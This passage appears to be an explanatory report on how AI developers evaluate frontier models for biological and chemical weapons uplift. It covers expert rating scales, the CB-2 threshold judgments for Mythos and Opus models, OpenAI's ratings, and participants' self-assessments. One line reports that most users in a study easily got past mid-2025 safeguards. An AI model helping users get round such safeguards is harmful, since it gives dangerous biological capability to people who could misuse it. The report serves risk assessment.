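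Human testers of Mythos 5.1 used a version without the usual safeguards and generally had web search and research tools, so the results reflect what the model can do with retrieval. But the expert tests measured uplift by rating, not by comparison with an internet-only group. The scale runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

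Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The laboratory novices had also had difficulty catching errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same judgment on both thresholds and reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. In June 2026, Anthropic called its judgment that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

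Anthropic already treats several models as CB-1, so its assessments now focus on experts, as MCNAIR noted in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision. Tests of whether a model can replace a leading specialist provide little new evidence about novices.

OpenAI has its own scale, which includes the levels High and Critical. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant High for biology and chemistry, according to tokenfeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces its first Critical rating, for the later GPT-6 Astra, but that rating is for cybersecurity and doesn't measure the model's biological risk.

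Anthropic's newest model, released in November 2026, comes in two versions. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, but organizations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of mid-2025, so newer safeguards of this kind have to work better.

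*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also places below CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed literature well, which suggests that it had access to papers, but it often cited work that was only superficially relevant. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

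In the two exercises, 27 of 32 participants thought that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. People may be poor judges of how much AI helps. During the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the group with AI came to think it was helping them less.
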